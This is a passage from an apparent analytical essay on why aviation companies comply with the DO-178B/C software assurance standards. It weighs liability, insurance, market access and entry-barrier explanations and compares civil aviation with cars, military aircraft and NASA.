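Helland and Tabarrok found that aircraft had about 11% fewer accidents once their makers were exempt. A second test, using only aircraft that turned 18 after the Act passed, gave almost the same result. When they treated the Act as if it had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should. The published version of the study raised the estimate to 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

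The explanation is less certain than the fall in accidents. The share of exempt aircraft in active use dropped by about 5%, which fits the explanation. Night flying appeared to fall by 67%, an implausibly large response to a change in the right to sue, but that estimate relies on survey data that includes only two years after the Act. A simpler comparison of 17- and 19-year-old aircraft showed a drop in accidents of about 15%, which was not statistically significant.

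Nelson and Drews (2008) reached a similar conclusion using a different approach in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*. They estimate that liability costs cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, and that the accident rate rose by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000 because people kept flying old aircraft. Higher prices also pushed some buyers towards home-built aircraft, which crash more often. If GAO's experts are right that lawsuits were only one cause of the slump, liability caused only part of the rise in the accident rate.

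The studies show that making manufacturers pay more can leave flying no safer, because owners and buyers respond too. Neither shows that liability fails to make manufacturers careful. Helland and Tabarrok deliberately held the manufacturer's work constant, since a manufacturer can't redesign an aircraft when it turns 18. The Act also left most of the incentive to design new aircraft well. If claims arrive evenly over a 40-year life, 55% of them come after year 18, but at a discount rate of 7% they make up only about a quarter of the expected cost.

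Peterman gives a first-hand account of how liability affected engineering. He concedes that engineers paid more attention to how parts might fail and whether people could survive a crash, and that those who had testified in court became better engineers. But document requests sometimes took up 20% of engineering staff time, and for one line of engines, litigation costs and losses from 1982 to 1992 averaged 51% of what the company spent on engineering. One manufacturer removed advice on getting out of cloud from its manuals because lawyers argued that it encouraged untrained pilots to fly into cloud. Peterman concludes that little if any of the safety improvement came from lawsuits. Manufacturers were campaigning for the Act at the time, so he had reason to play down the benefits.

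### Insurance and military contracts

Insurers could make the distant risk of a lawsuit affect a company's costs every year by charging careful companies less. Aircraft makers buy product liability cover from a small group of specialist insurers, many of them in the Lloyd's of London market, who usually share the larger policies. There seems to be no public evidence that these insurers set premiums by software level or by the quality of a company's verification.

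Insurers would find it hard to base premiums on how thoroughly software is verified. Every airliner maker has to satisfy the authorities about its software, so compliance does not separate good risks from bad ones. Software also causes too few accidents for an insurer to estimate how much less it would pay out on a Level A project than on a Level B one. The airline studies found that premiums do respond to crashes, but by then the software is already in service. If two suppliers pay the same premium, the one that spends more on verification gets nothing back from its insurer. Insurance can even weaken the incentive to verify by paying for losses that the company would otherwise bear. This matters less for the largest accidents, since insurers covered only about 5% of what Boeing owed airlines after the 737 MAX crashes.

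Military suppliers have a defence that civil aircraft makers lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure had held it shut. The US Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A supplier that can trace every requirement to a test can more easily prove that its equipment met the specifications. But because the defence can protect a supplier even when the approved design is dangerous, it gives the supplier less reason to improve the design.

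### Whether lawsuits can explain MC/DC

Critics of the liability explanation can point out that lawsuits are too slow and unpredictable to produce anything as specific as DO-178C. Thirteen years after the Sikkelee crash, the courts were still deciding whether the case could go ahead. A jury that finds a maker negligent does not say how many tests would have been enough. Airliner software also causes so few crashes that judges have probably had few chances to consider MC/DC.

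One answer is that a company values a written rule more when it cannot predict what a jury will consider reasonable. The more specific the rule, the easier compliance is to prove. Flying's *Manufacturer Mandates* describes a similar effect elsewhere in aviation, where light-aircraft makers, highly motivated by product liability, set strict requirements for training, maintenance and operation. Lawsuits may also affect the regulator. Peterman says that approvals became harder to get from FAA engineers whose earlier approvals had come up in court, though he admits that nobody had documented this.

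In the 1999 survey of practitioners, most Level A respondents expected their companies to cut MC/DC sharply or drop it if DO-178B did not require it. Those companies would still have faced lawsuits, which suggests that fear of liability was not enough by itself to make them pay for MC/DC. A defender of the liability explanation could reply that without the requirement, no expert witness could blame a company for leaving MC/DC out. But then liability can help enforce the requirement only after it exists, and something else must explain how it got into the standard.

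## Access to the market and the ability to pass on the cost

Wanting to sell aircraft is reason enough for a company to comply with DO-178C, even if it does not fear lawsuits or bad publicity. A US statute bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, so no airline will buy an aircraft that cannot get one. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed, performs properly and meets the regulations.

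The calculation for market access is much simpler than the one for accidents. Assurance on a project the size of the Brazilian one costs about $17 million at $100 a line. If the aircraft is expected to earn its maker $1 billion and cannot be sold without approval, the maker will pay the $17 million even if it thinks the work prevents no accidents.

### Why almost nobody proposes another method

DO-178C is formally voluntary. Advisory Circular 20-115D, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of satisfying the regulations. A company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in full. The European counterpart is also voluntary, but EASA requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety and approves it separately for each product or piece of equipment, so a company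 would need a new approval for its next aircraft.

In practice, nearly everyone uses the standard. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes DO-178B as the primary route to approval of airliner software for about two decades. The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) shows why other routes are unattractive. The applicant has to describe the intent of each objective it wants to replace and show that its own method gives the same assurance, using industry practice, research findings or other evidence. It should reach agreement with the FAA before it starts. The FAA normally records the negotiation in an issue paper, a document for settling unusual questions on one project. The applicant may still have to supply requirements, design, source code, test cases and review results, so it adds a negotiation and avoids little of the paperwork.

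Even describing an objective's intent can be difficult because, as Rushby points out, DO-178B does not state the intent of most objectives. A test method that found as many faults as MC/DC might still not be an acceptable substitute, because MC/DC also forces companies to write detailed requirements and exposes code that can never run.

The FAA also warns that other authorities may reject an alternative method it has accepted. Saving $3 million with such a method is not worthwhile if it puts deliveries to Europe at risk.

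The FAA has looked for a more flexible approach. Heimdahl and colleagues found no replacement for DO-178B, but an international group that the FAA first convened in the mid-2010s has reduced the aims of existing standards to three "Overarching Properties". Daw and Holloway explain them in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. Intent means that the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete. Correctness means that the system does what the description says under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the description has no unacceptable effect. For the ground spoilers, the three properties cover whether the rule about weight, wheels and lever is right, whether the code follows it, and whether any leftover code could move the panels.

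The group also tried to write criteria for judging whether a product had the properties, but case studies in 2018 exposed flaws in that approach, so it published the properties alone. Beecher, Holloway and Graydon (2021) hoped the FAA might eventually accept the properties as a means of compliance. Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies, though some are demonstrators or apply the properties to an existing system. In one, on a neural network that monitors a battery, the developers could not fully show intent or correctness because they could not establish that their data were representative. An applicant who uses the properties has more freedom but knows less in advance about what will satisfy the authority.

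### One supplier's route to several markets

A French company that makes a computer for calculating an aircraft's speed and altitude first applies to EASA for an authorisation under a European technical standard order (ETSO), which sets the minimum performance for one type of equipment. The American equivalent is a TSO. For these authorisations, DO-178C is closer to compulsory than the advisory circular suggests. Under the TSO template in the FAA's *Software and AEH Updates*, makers must develop their software according to DO-178C, so a maker who wants to use another method needs the FAA to approve a deviation.

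The training company Sassofia's *FAA EASA TSO ETSO Considerations* (2025) notes that the authorisation does not allow anyone to install the computer. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that the computer works safely in the aircraft as part of type certification, and a company refitting an older aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. A supplier with poor evidence can therefore delay an aircraft worth far more than the computer, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to require DO-178C in the contract.

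The French company once needed a second approval, from the FAA, to sell the computer in the United States. According to the FAA's *"Reciprocal Acceptance" Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023), industry asked the authorities for many years to drop this step because it believed the step added no safety. Since March 2018, the FAA and EASA have accepted each other's equipment approvals without issuing their own. The FAA has similar arrangements with Canada and Brazil. The arrangements also cover deviations, so a supplier with an unusual method runs less risk of rejection abroad than an aircraft manufacturer does. However, the FAA does not automatically accept equipment that EASA has approved for companies outside the EU, such as those in Switzerland or China.

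Common rules for software make this trust easier. Aviation Today (2017) reports that EASA spent two years working on the current European text with the FAA and industry associations, and expected it to lead to more mutual recognition. In their joint proposal, the two agencies predicted no effect on safety but some economic benefits from simpler certification.

The following invented figures illustrate the value of recognition. The French computer has 50,000 lines of code, its assurance costs $5 million, and the company can sell 800 units in Europe and 1,200 elsewhere at $50,000 each.

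| Situation | Total assurance cost | Units sold | Cost per unit | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in Europe only | $5 million | 800 | $6,250 | 12.5% |
| Four markets accept the same evidence | $5 million | 2,000 | $2,500 | 5% |
| Four markets each require their own | $20 million | 2,000 | $10,000 | 20% |

Recognition of whole aircraft is less complete. The FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page lists procedures, last amended in June 2025, for approving imported designs. Rockwell Collins partly blamed its high certification costs on the difficulty of getting approval in several countries.

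A company can also reuse the same evidence for many years. The FAA lets a company put unmodified software into a new aircraft based on the original approval if the software's service record is acceptable and its level is high enough. Companies with sound DO-178B processes may keep using them for new software if they have already used those processes for a certified product at the same level or higher and do not claim compliance with DO-178C. A company setting up new processes should follow DO-178C.

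### When customers ask for the certificate

A company can usually sell a safety controller to a refinery without any authority approving its software. IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment, which at SIL 4 must come from a separate organisation, but it does not require a certificate. The pressure to get one comes from customers. If a refinery's purchase specification calls for a controller with a SIL 2 certificate from exida or one of the TÜV companies, the refinery will reject a controller without one before comparing prices.

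The refinery asks for a certificate so that it doesn't have to collect the safety evidence itself. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, an operator can choose a device developed to IEC 61508 or justify one from its own experience. For continuous use at SIL 2, service history alone would have to cover about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take more than three years at a plant with 100 of the devices and 34 years at a plant with ten. The maker of a certified device collects the evidence once for all its customers.

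As with aviation approvals, one certificate can support sales in many countries, since large operators buy worldwide and know the same certifiers. But industrial customers can waive their demand for a certificate, which airlines cannot do with airworthiness certificates. One of the two plants that Esparza and Hochleitner described had bought sensors with no safety certification. The maker also chooses its own certifier, and if customers check only that a certificate exists, it has an incentive to choose the least demanding certifier. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to satisfy the authority in every country where it wants to sell. There seem to be no public figures on how many orders depend on a certificate, so it is hard to say how strongly customers across industry push makers to certify.

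### Who ends up paying

A company may need approval and still be unable to afford it. Airliner makers could bear the cost partly because their rivals had to pay it too, so none could undercut the others by skipping the work. Kesseler and van de Sluis, at the Dutch aerospace laboratory, wrote that DO-178B gave competing companies a worldwide "level playing field". If assurance added $650,000 to the cost of each airliner, a manufacturer allowed to skip it could take $65 million off an order for 100 aircraft without earning any less than a rival that complied.

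Assurance is also a fixed cost, so its share of the price falls with every unit built:

assurance share of the price = assurance cost / (number built × price)

The table applies this formula at $100 a line. The prices and production runs are assumptions. The airliner's line count, 6.5 million, is the figure often quoted for the Boeing 787.

| Product | Assurance cost | Number built | Cost per unit | Assumed price | Share of price |
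|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | $650 million | 1,000 | $650,000 | $100 million | 0.65% |
| Airliner that sells badly | $650 million | 100 | $6.5 million | $100 million | 6.5% |
| Business jet with 170,000 lines | $17 million | 300 | $57,000 | $40 million | 0.14% |
| Cockpit computer with 50,000 lines | $5 million | 2,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 | 5% |
| Cockpit computer that sells badly | $5 million | 200 | $25,000 | $50,000 | 50% |

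The airliner figures are probably too high in one respect, since much of the software is below Level A and costs less per line. But they leave out the cost of capital. If the manufacturer spends the money an average of 12 years before it delivers the aircraft, and could otherwise have earned 7% a year, it has to recover about $1.46 million per aircraft instead of $650,000. That is still only 1.5% of the price. Over the 3,000 hours a year for 33 years that Rushby assumed, it comes to $15 per flight hour, or about 7 cents for each of 200 passengers. Rushby also notes that recent aircraft types have production runs in the thousands, which would lower the cost per aircraft.

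Manufacturers cannot always add this amount to the price. Money already spent on assurance does not raise the cost of building another aircraft, so a company desperate for an order may sell too cheaply to recover it. But in the long run, no company will launch a new airliner unless it expects the price to cover development. Buyers of large airliners have had little choice beyond Boeing and Airbus, and both have to comply. Airlines and their passengers therefore probably bear most of the cost, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

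Suppliers are in a weaker position. An aircraft manufacturer can make several suppliers compete and agree a fixed price before anyone knows how much verification the software will need. The supplier would have to pay for an overrun like the Brazilian project's, which came to about $10 million at $1,000 a day.

Military programmes can remove this risk. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee, so extra verification doesn't have to reduce the company's profit. But governments also sign fixed-price contracts, and Lockheed paid for the C-130J's new avionics itself. Military money made the cost of compliance easier for some companies to bear, but it does little to explain why makers of purely civil equipment accepted that cost.

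### Why industry helped to write a strict rule

Companies follow DO-178C because they need approval, but that does not explain why they helped write such a demanding standard. Rushby notes that the committees that develop it include all interested parties, so industry had a say in every version. If companies had wanted only the cheapest route to market, they could have pushed for a standard without MC/DC.

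One reply is that companies would have had to satisfy the FAA even without DO-178, because the agency has to decide whether each aircraft is properly designed. Without a common standard, its engineers would have asked each company for whatever evidence they thought necessary. Something like this happened under DO-178B with newer techniques such as model-based development and formal methods, for which the guidance might come from an issue paper on a particular project. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) lists clear guidance on model-based development among the goals of the revision that produced DO-178C. That revision began in December 2004 and took seven years, although it was meant to leave the overall burden unchanged.

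Case-by-case demands can cost more even if they are usually milder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a written rule costs an aircraft manufacturer $10 million every time. Without the rule, there is an 80% chance that the authority asks for only $6 million of work. There is a 20% chance that it asks for $20 million and raises the matter so late that the aircraft is delayed by six months. If the manufacturer has $5 billion tied up in the aircraft at 7% a year, the delay costs $175 million:

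expected cost without the rule = 0.8 × $6 million + 0.2 × ($20 million + $175 million) = $43.8 million

The manufacturer should prefer the written rule even if it cost $40 million. The 1999 survey showed that inconsistent guidance was a problem even with DO-178B in place.

Predictability explains why companies wanted a written rule, but it doesn't fully explain why they accepted a strict one, because a lenient rule could be just as predictable. But if DO-178B had left out something the FAA considered essential, the FAA could have demanded it project by project, and the uncertainty would have returned. Companies therefore had reason to agree to whatever would satisfy the regulators, including MC/DC, but no reason to go further. Established manufacturers may also have minded a strict rule less because it was harder on small firms trying to enter the market.

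## The entry-barrier explanation

A rule that costs an established company money can still leave it better off if it costs competitors more. According to the entry-barrier explanation, avionics and aircraft makers accepted DO-178B and DO-178C because the expense kept new companies out. If so, the expense was one reason they wanted the standard.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The best-known version of this argument comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler acknowledged that governments sometimes thrust regulation upon an industry, but argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He thought an industry would usually prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy, because new companies would enter to claim a share of the cash. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try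 to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines and had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

The FAA does not ration approvals in this way. A company that satisfies the rules can get a type certificate no matter how many competitors already have one, so DO-178C can limit entry only by making it expensive.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how expense could serve the same purpose. It compares raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rivals close. The large company loses money immediately and may never get it back. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they immediately produce less or charge more, and it profits even if they all survive. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while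 costing the dominant company almost nothing.

In their model, a dominant company sets the price and many small rivals follow it. A rule benefits the dominant company if it pushes up the price by more than that company's own average cost. This happens when:

rise in rivals' marginal cost / rise in dominant company's average cost > 1 + *e* / (*s* × (1 − *m*))

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, and *m* is the dominant company's market share. The other two terms measure how strongly buyers (*e*) and rival producers (*s*) respond to price. If *m* is 0.5, *e* is 0.5 and *s* is 2, the right-hand side is 1.5. A rule that adds $500 to the dominant company's average cost must then add more than $750 to its rivals' marginal cost.

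DO-178C fits this formula badly, because assurance is a fixed cost that hardly changes marginal cost. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost gives rivals who stay in the market no reason to produce less. It helps the dominant company only if some rivals leave or never enter, which Salop and Scheffman also considered possible.

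### A small company and a large one

Suppose two companies each make a cockpit display that costs $10,000 to build and sells for $12,000. A new standard would cost each company $5 million. These figures are invented.

| | Company selling 100 units | Company selling 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without the standard | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Assurance cost per unit | $50,000 | $500 |
| Result with the standard, at the same price | Loss of $4.8 million | Profit of $15 million |
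| Lowest price that covers all costs | $60,000 | $10,500 |

The small company has to leave the market. But the large company is $5 million worse off too, and taking over the small company's 100 sales recovers only $200,000. To come out ahead, it also has to raise its price by more than about $475, or 4%. Another large manufacturer could prevent that by keeping its own price at $12,000. New companies are less of a threat because, at a price of $12,475, an entrant would have to sell about 2,000 displays to recover its $5 million.

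An established company therefore has reason to want the standard only if it faces little competition from companies its own size or fears small companies that would otherwise grow. Once it has spent the $5 million, however, abolishing the standard would save it nothing on that display and would let in competitors who never had to pay. So the same company could reasonably oppose a proposed standard and defend it ten years later.

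Entrants can sometimes avoid part of the cost by buying software, such as RTI's, with the certification evidence already prepared, or by buying a complete display from an established supplier. The barrier is also lower under IEC 61508, because industrial customers can accept equipment without a certificate.

### Evidence that the cost falls harder on small companies

The 1999 survey of practitioners offers some direct evidence. Hayhurst and colleagues found that staff at companies with more DO-178B approvals tended to think quality assurance cost less, and the correlation was statistically significant. They suggested that these companies may spread the cost of the necessary staff and systems over several projects. If so, a large company would have two advantages, since it can also spread the cost of each project over more units.

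The finding rests on respondents' opinions of cost, not accounting records, and companies with many approvals may have learned what satisfies the FAA. Quality assurance is also one of the cheaper activities (58% of all respondents called its cost small or negligible), so a similar difference for MC/DC would matter much more.

Large companies may also have easier access to people who can approve certification data. In the survey, over 93% of the Designated Engineering Representatives who replied worked for a manufacturer or supplier rather than as independent consultants, and about three-quarters of the representatives could approve Level A data. A large company can keep a representative busy all year, but a small one may have to hire a consultant or wait for the FAA.

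Even so, DO-178B had not driven out every company with few projects. About 46% of survey respondents worked for companies that had five or fewer projects approved a year, and 68% worked in software teams of 15 people or fewer. However, a small team can belong to a very large company, and the survey could not reach people whose companies had given up on certification or never attempted it.

Certification budgets of new aircraft makers would be better evidence, but they are hard to separate from other spending. Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation, which are developing electric air taxis, each report hundreds of millions of dollars a year in research and development, which covers designing and building the aircraft as well as getting it approved. The $17 million of assurance for a project the size of the Brazilian one would be a small part of such a budget, so if these companies fail to reach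 the market, the cost of DO-178C alone is unlikely to be the reason. It could, however, determine whether a company with a tenth of their money reaches the market.

The prices of light-aircraft instruments allow a more direct comparison. Americans who build their own aircraft can fly them under experimental certificates and fit instruments that the FAA has not approved. Some manufacturers sell much the same instrument for both amateur-built and certified aircraft. When Garmin introduced its G5 flight display in 2016, the list price was about $1,200 for amateur-built aircraft and about $2,150 for certified ones.

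The $950 price difference doesn't measure assurance cost alone, because it also reflects the approval to install the display in several hundred aircraft models, any differences in what came in the box, and what owners were willing to pay. It still illustrates the advantage of volume. If all of the $950 went towards approval, 5,000 sales would raise $4.75 million, while 500 would raise $475,000.

New companies can also enter through the amateur-built market. Dynon, an American company, began by selling displays for amateur-built aircraft and later won FAA approval to install its displays in some certified light aircraft. It could earn money and gain experience before paying for approval, which a maker of airliner equipment cannot do.

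### The 2017 rewrite of the rules for small aircraft

Part 23 of the US aviation regulations covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. The rewrite of Part 23 partly tests the barrier explanation, because it shows how established companies responded to a proposal to make certification cheaper.

The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) describes the complaint behind the entry-barrier explanation. The old rules sorted aircraft by weight and engine type, on the assumption that light aircraft were simple. Manufacturers then began building fast, complex light aircraft. The FAA responded with stricter rules, often based on those for airliners, and some of the stricter rules ended up applying to simple aircraft too. Certifying a new small aircraft came to take what the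 FAA called "excessive time and resources".

New technology made matters worse. If the rules did not cover a design feature, the manufacturer needed an exemption, a set of special conditions, or a finding that the design was equally safe. An exemption or such a finding could take the FAA 4 to 12 months. A committee of regulators and industry representatives set up by the FAA in 2011 reported that manufacturers commonly believed the only way to reduce the business risk was to avoid novel designs. According to AIN's *ARC Studies Part 23 Reform* (2012), the committee hoped to double safety while cutting costs by up to half.

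Congress took up the complaint in the *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013*. It found that the average small aeroplane in the United States was 40 years old and blamed "regulatory barriers" for the lack of innovation and investment. Twenty years earlier, manufacturers had blamed lawsuits for much of the same decline. The Act gave the FAA until December 2015 to issue new rules. The FAA published them a year late, and they took effect on 30 August 2017.

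The new Part 23 replaced detailed design requirements with broad safety goals. A manufacturer can meet the goals by following an FAA-accepted industry standard, or it can propose its own method. For example, the old rule on lightning protection applied the same requirements to every aircraft, while the new one exempts an aircraft if the applicant shows that it is unlikely to encounter lightning.

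The rewrite left DO-178C in place. The new rule on equipment requires failures to be reasonably less likely the more harm they would do, but it sets no numerical limits. Earlier FAA guidance had already relaxed the software requirements somewhat for small aircraft. In the simplest single-engine aircraft, a function whose failure would be catastrophic could use Level C software, while an airliner would need Level A.

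The FAA's estimate of the savings was surprisingly small. Over 20 years, it expected cost savings of $9.9 million and safety benefits of $17.9 million, against costs of $3.9 million. Part of the saving would come from reduced paperwork. Manufacturers had been filing about 37 applications a year for special treatment, and the FAA assumed that the new rules would halve the work. It estimated that this would save applicants about $1.1 million over 20 years, or $54,000 a year for the whole industry.

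That is tiny compared with the committee's goal of halving the cost of certification. The paperwork estimate covers only hours of work, not the cost of a delayed aircraft or the value of designs that nobody dared to try. Manufacturers may have been complaining mostly about those losses.

The FAA hoped the new rules would bring in new manufacturers, and its cost estimate assumed five new type certificates. Early results were mixed. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020) found delays in the first reviews, partly because FAA engineers lacked guidance and were unsure how much detail to ask for. This uncertainty may hurt newcomers most, since an established company knows better what the FAA has accepted before. AIN (2020) reported that GAO also told the FAA to do more to evaluate whether the changes were working as intended.

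The effect on entry is hard to measure. The FAA admitted that it did not know of every company still making small aircraft and could not force small firms to disclose their revenue or number of employees. One manufacturer complained that the analysis of small businesses rested on five firms, one of which had not operated for eight years. In 2022 the FAA also decided to certify winged air taxis such as Joby's as a special class of aircraft instead of as ordinary Part 23 aeroplanes, so even if many new air taxi makers succeed, the Part 23 rewrite may have had little to do with it.

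### Established companies that asked for lower costs

Established manufacturers supported the rewrite, which they should have opposed if they valued certification as a barrier. Their trade group, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), co-chaired the committee. GAMA's president backed the bill because it would "cut certification costs in half", according to *Bill would set timeline for aircraft certification reform*, a report from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. AviationPros' *GAMA Praises Part 23 Final Rule* (2016) reports that GAMA later called the final rule a breakthrough for the light end of the industry.

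This counts against the barrier explanation but does not refute it. Established manufacturers also want to launch new models, so they benefit from cheaper certification. They also risked little, because the old methods of compliance remained available, according to AOPA's *Part 23 reform*. In GAMA's *Rule will improve safety, help transform the GA market*, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a sponsor of the Act, complained of red tape that slowed down small aircraft makers. Her example was Cirrus, which was already selling certified aircraft.

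Garmin's position is more telling because it concerned the assurance of electronics. In its comments on the proposed rule, Garmin objected that design assurance is based on the harm a device could do by failing, without regard to the accidents it could prevent. Its example was equipment that warns pilots they are about to fly into the ground. Garmin asked the FAA to take the benefit into account, and the trade associations asked it to accept a higher chance of failure in equipment that improves safety. The FAA refused because it did not want to create a special class of equipment. Garmin already had the staff and procedures to meet the existing requirements, and the change would also have helped smaller competitors, so Garmin would have had little reason to ask for it if it relied on the cost of assurance to keep them out.

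Companies also complained about certifying airliner software. In the 1990s, RTCA's certification task force, Task Force 4, concluded that the FAA's process had not kept pace with the growth of aviation and that this was raising manufacturers' costs. Similar complaints about software led to the FAA's streamlining programme, which produced the 1999 survey. Hayhurst and colleagues report that more than 120 people attended the programme's first workshop, including makers of airliners and light aircraft and their suppliers. Participants said, among other things, that DO-178B left too little room for innovation and that its advantage over other accepted practices was unclear.

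Rockwell Collins was one of the companies best placed to benefit from a barrier to entry, yet Aviation Week reported that certification was costing it more than product development. DO-178C explains only part of that cost, but a burden this large is very different from the almost costless standard that Salop and Scheffman had in mind.

Complaining is easy, and a company can resent the expense while being glad that its competitors face it too, so the industry's revision of the standard is better evidence than its complaints. By 2004, established companies had more than a decade of experience with DO-178B. If they had wanted to make entry harder, they could have pressed for extra objectives that their large teams could absorb more easily than a newcomer could. The committee instead decided not to make the standard stricter.

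### A barrier sought or merely enjoyed

A company can benefit from a barrier it never asked for. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's theory by arguing that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour large companies. US drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many small banks out of business.

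DO-178C could be the same kind of rule. Large companies would report lower costs whether they had campaigned for or against the standard, so the correlation in the 1999 survey cannot show whether they wanted it.

One sign that a rule was meant to protect incumbents is a feature with no other plausible purpose. Stigler found such features in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. The number of stations a truck serves affects how well it can compete with a railway, but not how much it damages the road. Across the 48 states, weight limits tended to be looser where the average rail journey was long, since trucks were less of a threat there.

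DO-178C does not favor established companies so blatantly. The software level depends on the worst effect of a failure, regardless of who wrote the software. The nearest thing to a privilege is that the FAA lets companies with established DO-178B processes keep using them, an option newcomers do not have. But this mainly saves those companies the expense of changing their procedures, and the two versions impose a similar burden.

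Committee and company documents could settle the question more directly. The papers of Special Committee 167, the RTCA committee that wrote DO-178B, might show who proposed MC/DC, who objected and whether small suppliers had a say. Evidence that large companies pushed for MC/DC after the FAA had said it could accept less would support the barrier explanation. So would an internal memo estimating what an objective would cost competitors, or a letter opposing a cheaper route for small firms when the FAA considered that route safe. Internal papers that discussed only accidents, approval and the company's own costs would count against the explanation.

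Salop and Scheffman treat long-run profitability for the dominant company as an element of intent to monopolise, but profit alone is weaker evidence because a company can also profit from a rule it opposed.

Public comments have a different weakness, because a company will give a safety reason whatever its motive. The old Part 23 required that no single failure could cause a catastrophe. When the FAA proposed to drop that wording, Rockwell Collins asked it to keep it and said it did not believe the FAA meant to change the policy. The FAA declined because it thought eliminating every theoretical single point of failure was virtually impossible. The comment fits either motive, since keeping the requirement might have prevented accidents and might also have forced small competitors to pay for backup equipment.

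## Industries where one of the pressures was missing

A company that makes airliner software needs regulatory approval, and an accident would damage its reputation and could lead victims' families to sue. Because companies face all these pressures at once, studying civil aviation alone can't show which one made them pay for compliance. Other industries lack one or more of these pressures, so comparing industries gives a rough way to separate the explanations.

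### American cars

Car makers in the United States are often sued over defects, and a defect can become a national scandal, as it did for Toyota. But they certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which NHTSA, the road safety regulator, describes as a minimum threshold of performance. NHTSA can test cars and order recalls, but it does not approve the software before a model goes on sale.

Liability and reputation alone do not seem to have been enough to produce a strict common standard early in the car industry. Computers began controlling car engines around 1980, but ISO 26262 did not appear until 2011, 29 years after the first DO-178 and 13 years after IEC 61508, from which the car industry adapted it. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, calls it the first comprehensive standard for safety-related electronics and software in cars. Before then, car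 makers had their own methods. The National Academies described those methods in a study of car electronics written while the final draft of ISO 26262 was out for ballot, and noted that manufacturers already had much at stake because of litigation.

ISO 26262 is fairly strict on paper, but following it is voluntary. At its highest level, it highly recommends MC/DC and calls for an independent safety assessment, though the assessor can work in another department of the same company. In a 2018 filing on automated driving, NHTSA wrote that ISO 26262 or good engineering practice already called for much of the documentation the agency was suggesting. NHTSA evidently expected developers to know the standard, but there seem to be no public figures on how many follow it in full.

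The delay may have had causes besides the lack of prior approval. A software failure in a car usually endangers fewer people than one in an airliner, and the driver can often brake to a stop. The standard may also have eventually appeared because of European rules rather than American lawsuits, since the same companies sell cars in Europe, where authorities approve each model before sale.

### Military aircraft and NASA

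A fighter jet needs no civil certificate, its pilot cannot choose another manufacturer, and the contractor has the defence against lawsuits that the Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle*. However, the government can refuse to accept the aircraft.

For a long time the US military did not use that power to demand DO-178B everywhere. The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2004) carried a warning on its cover that it was for guidance only and was not to be cited as a requirement. A draft policy from around 2001 applied DO-178B to transport aircraft, which share airspace with airliners, but left out fighters, bombers and unmanned aircraft.

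*Managing Certification for Software and AEH on Military Programs* (2014), which describes the work of the Chinook helicopter's certification team, reports that airworthiness requirements had increased demand for DO-178B on military programmes. It calls the detailed process control that the standard requires "a recent addition" to the military industry's technical culture, 22 years after DO-178B appeared. Boeing makes airliners as well as the Chinook, so the company as a whole knew the standard well. This suggests that the military side did not use DO-178B until the customer asked, despite the company's knowledge of it. But military contractors had followed the Pentagon's own software standards in the meantime.

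Other governments have made the civil standard closer to compulsory. DASA, Australia's military aviation authority, states in *Aviation Software* that companies achieve software assurance by properly applying DO-178C, and that other standards may need tailoring to satisfy the authority. The UK accepts the civil standards too, but lets older aircraft stay with an earlier military one. According to Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies*, armed forces voluntarily follow civil guidelines because the guidelines make aircraft safer, though a supplier quoted in the article describes civil customers as very strict about DO-178C.

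A military buyer that approves its own aircraft can also be too lenient, especially if it needs them soon. Rushby cites an independent review of a British Nimrod that crashed in 2006. The review found that the aircraft's safety case, the written argument that it was safe to fly, was worthless.

NASA approves its own flight software too. *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* (Nelson, 2003) describes the procedure for research aircraft at the Dryden centre. Engineers from outside the project review the software, and then it goes to an airworthiness board. The chair can approve it alone, ask a few experts for help, or call in the whole board.

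The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft, had a similar procedure even though its software put no lives at risk. No passenger could sue, and no outside authority had to certify the software. The laboratory apparently had independent engineers review the software because it could lose a mission.

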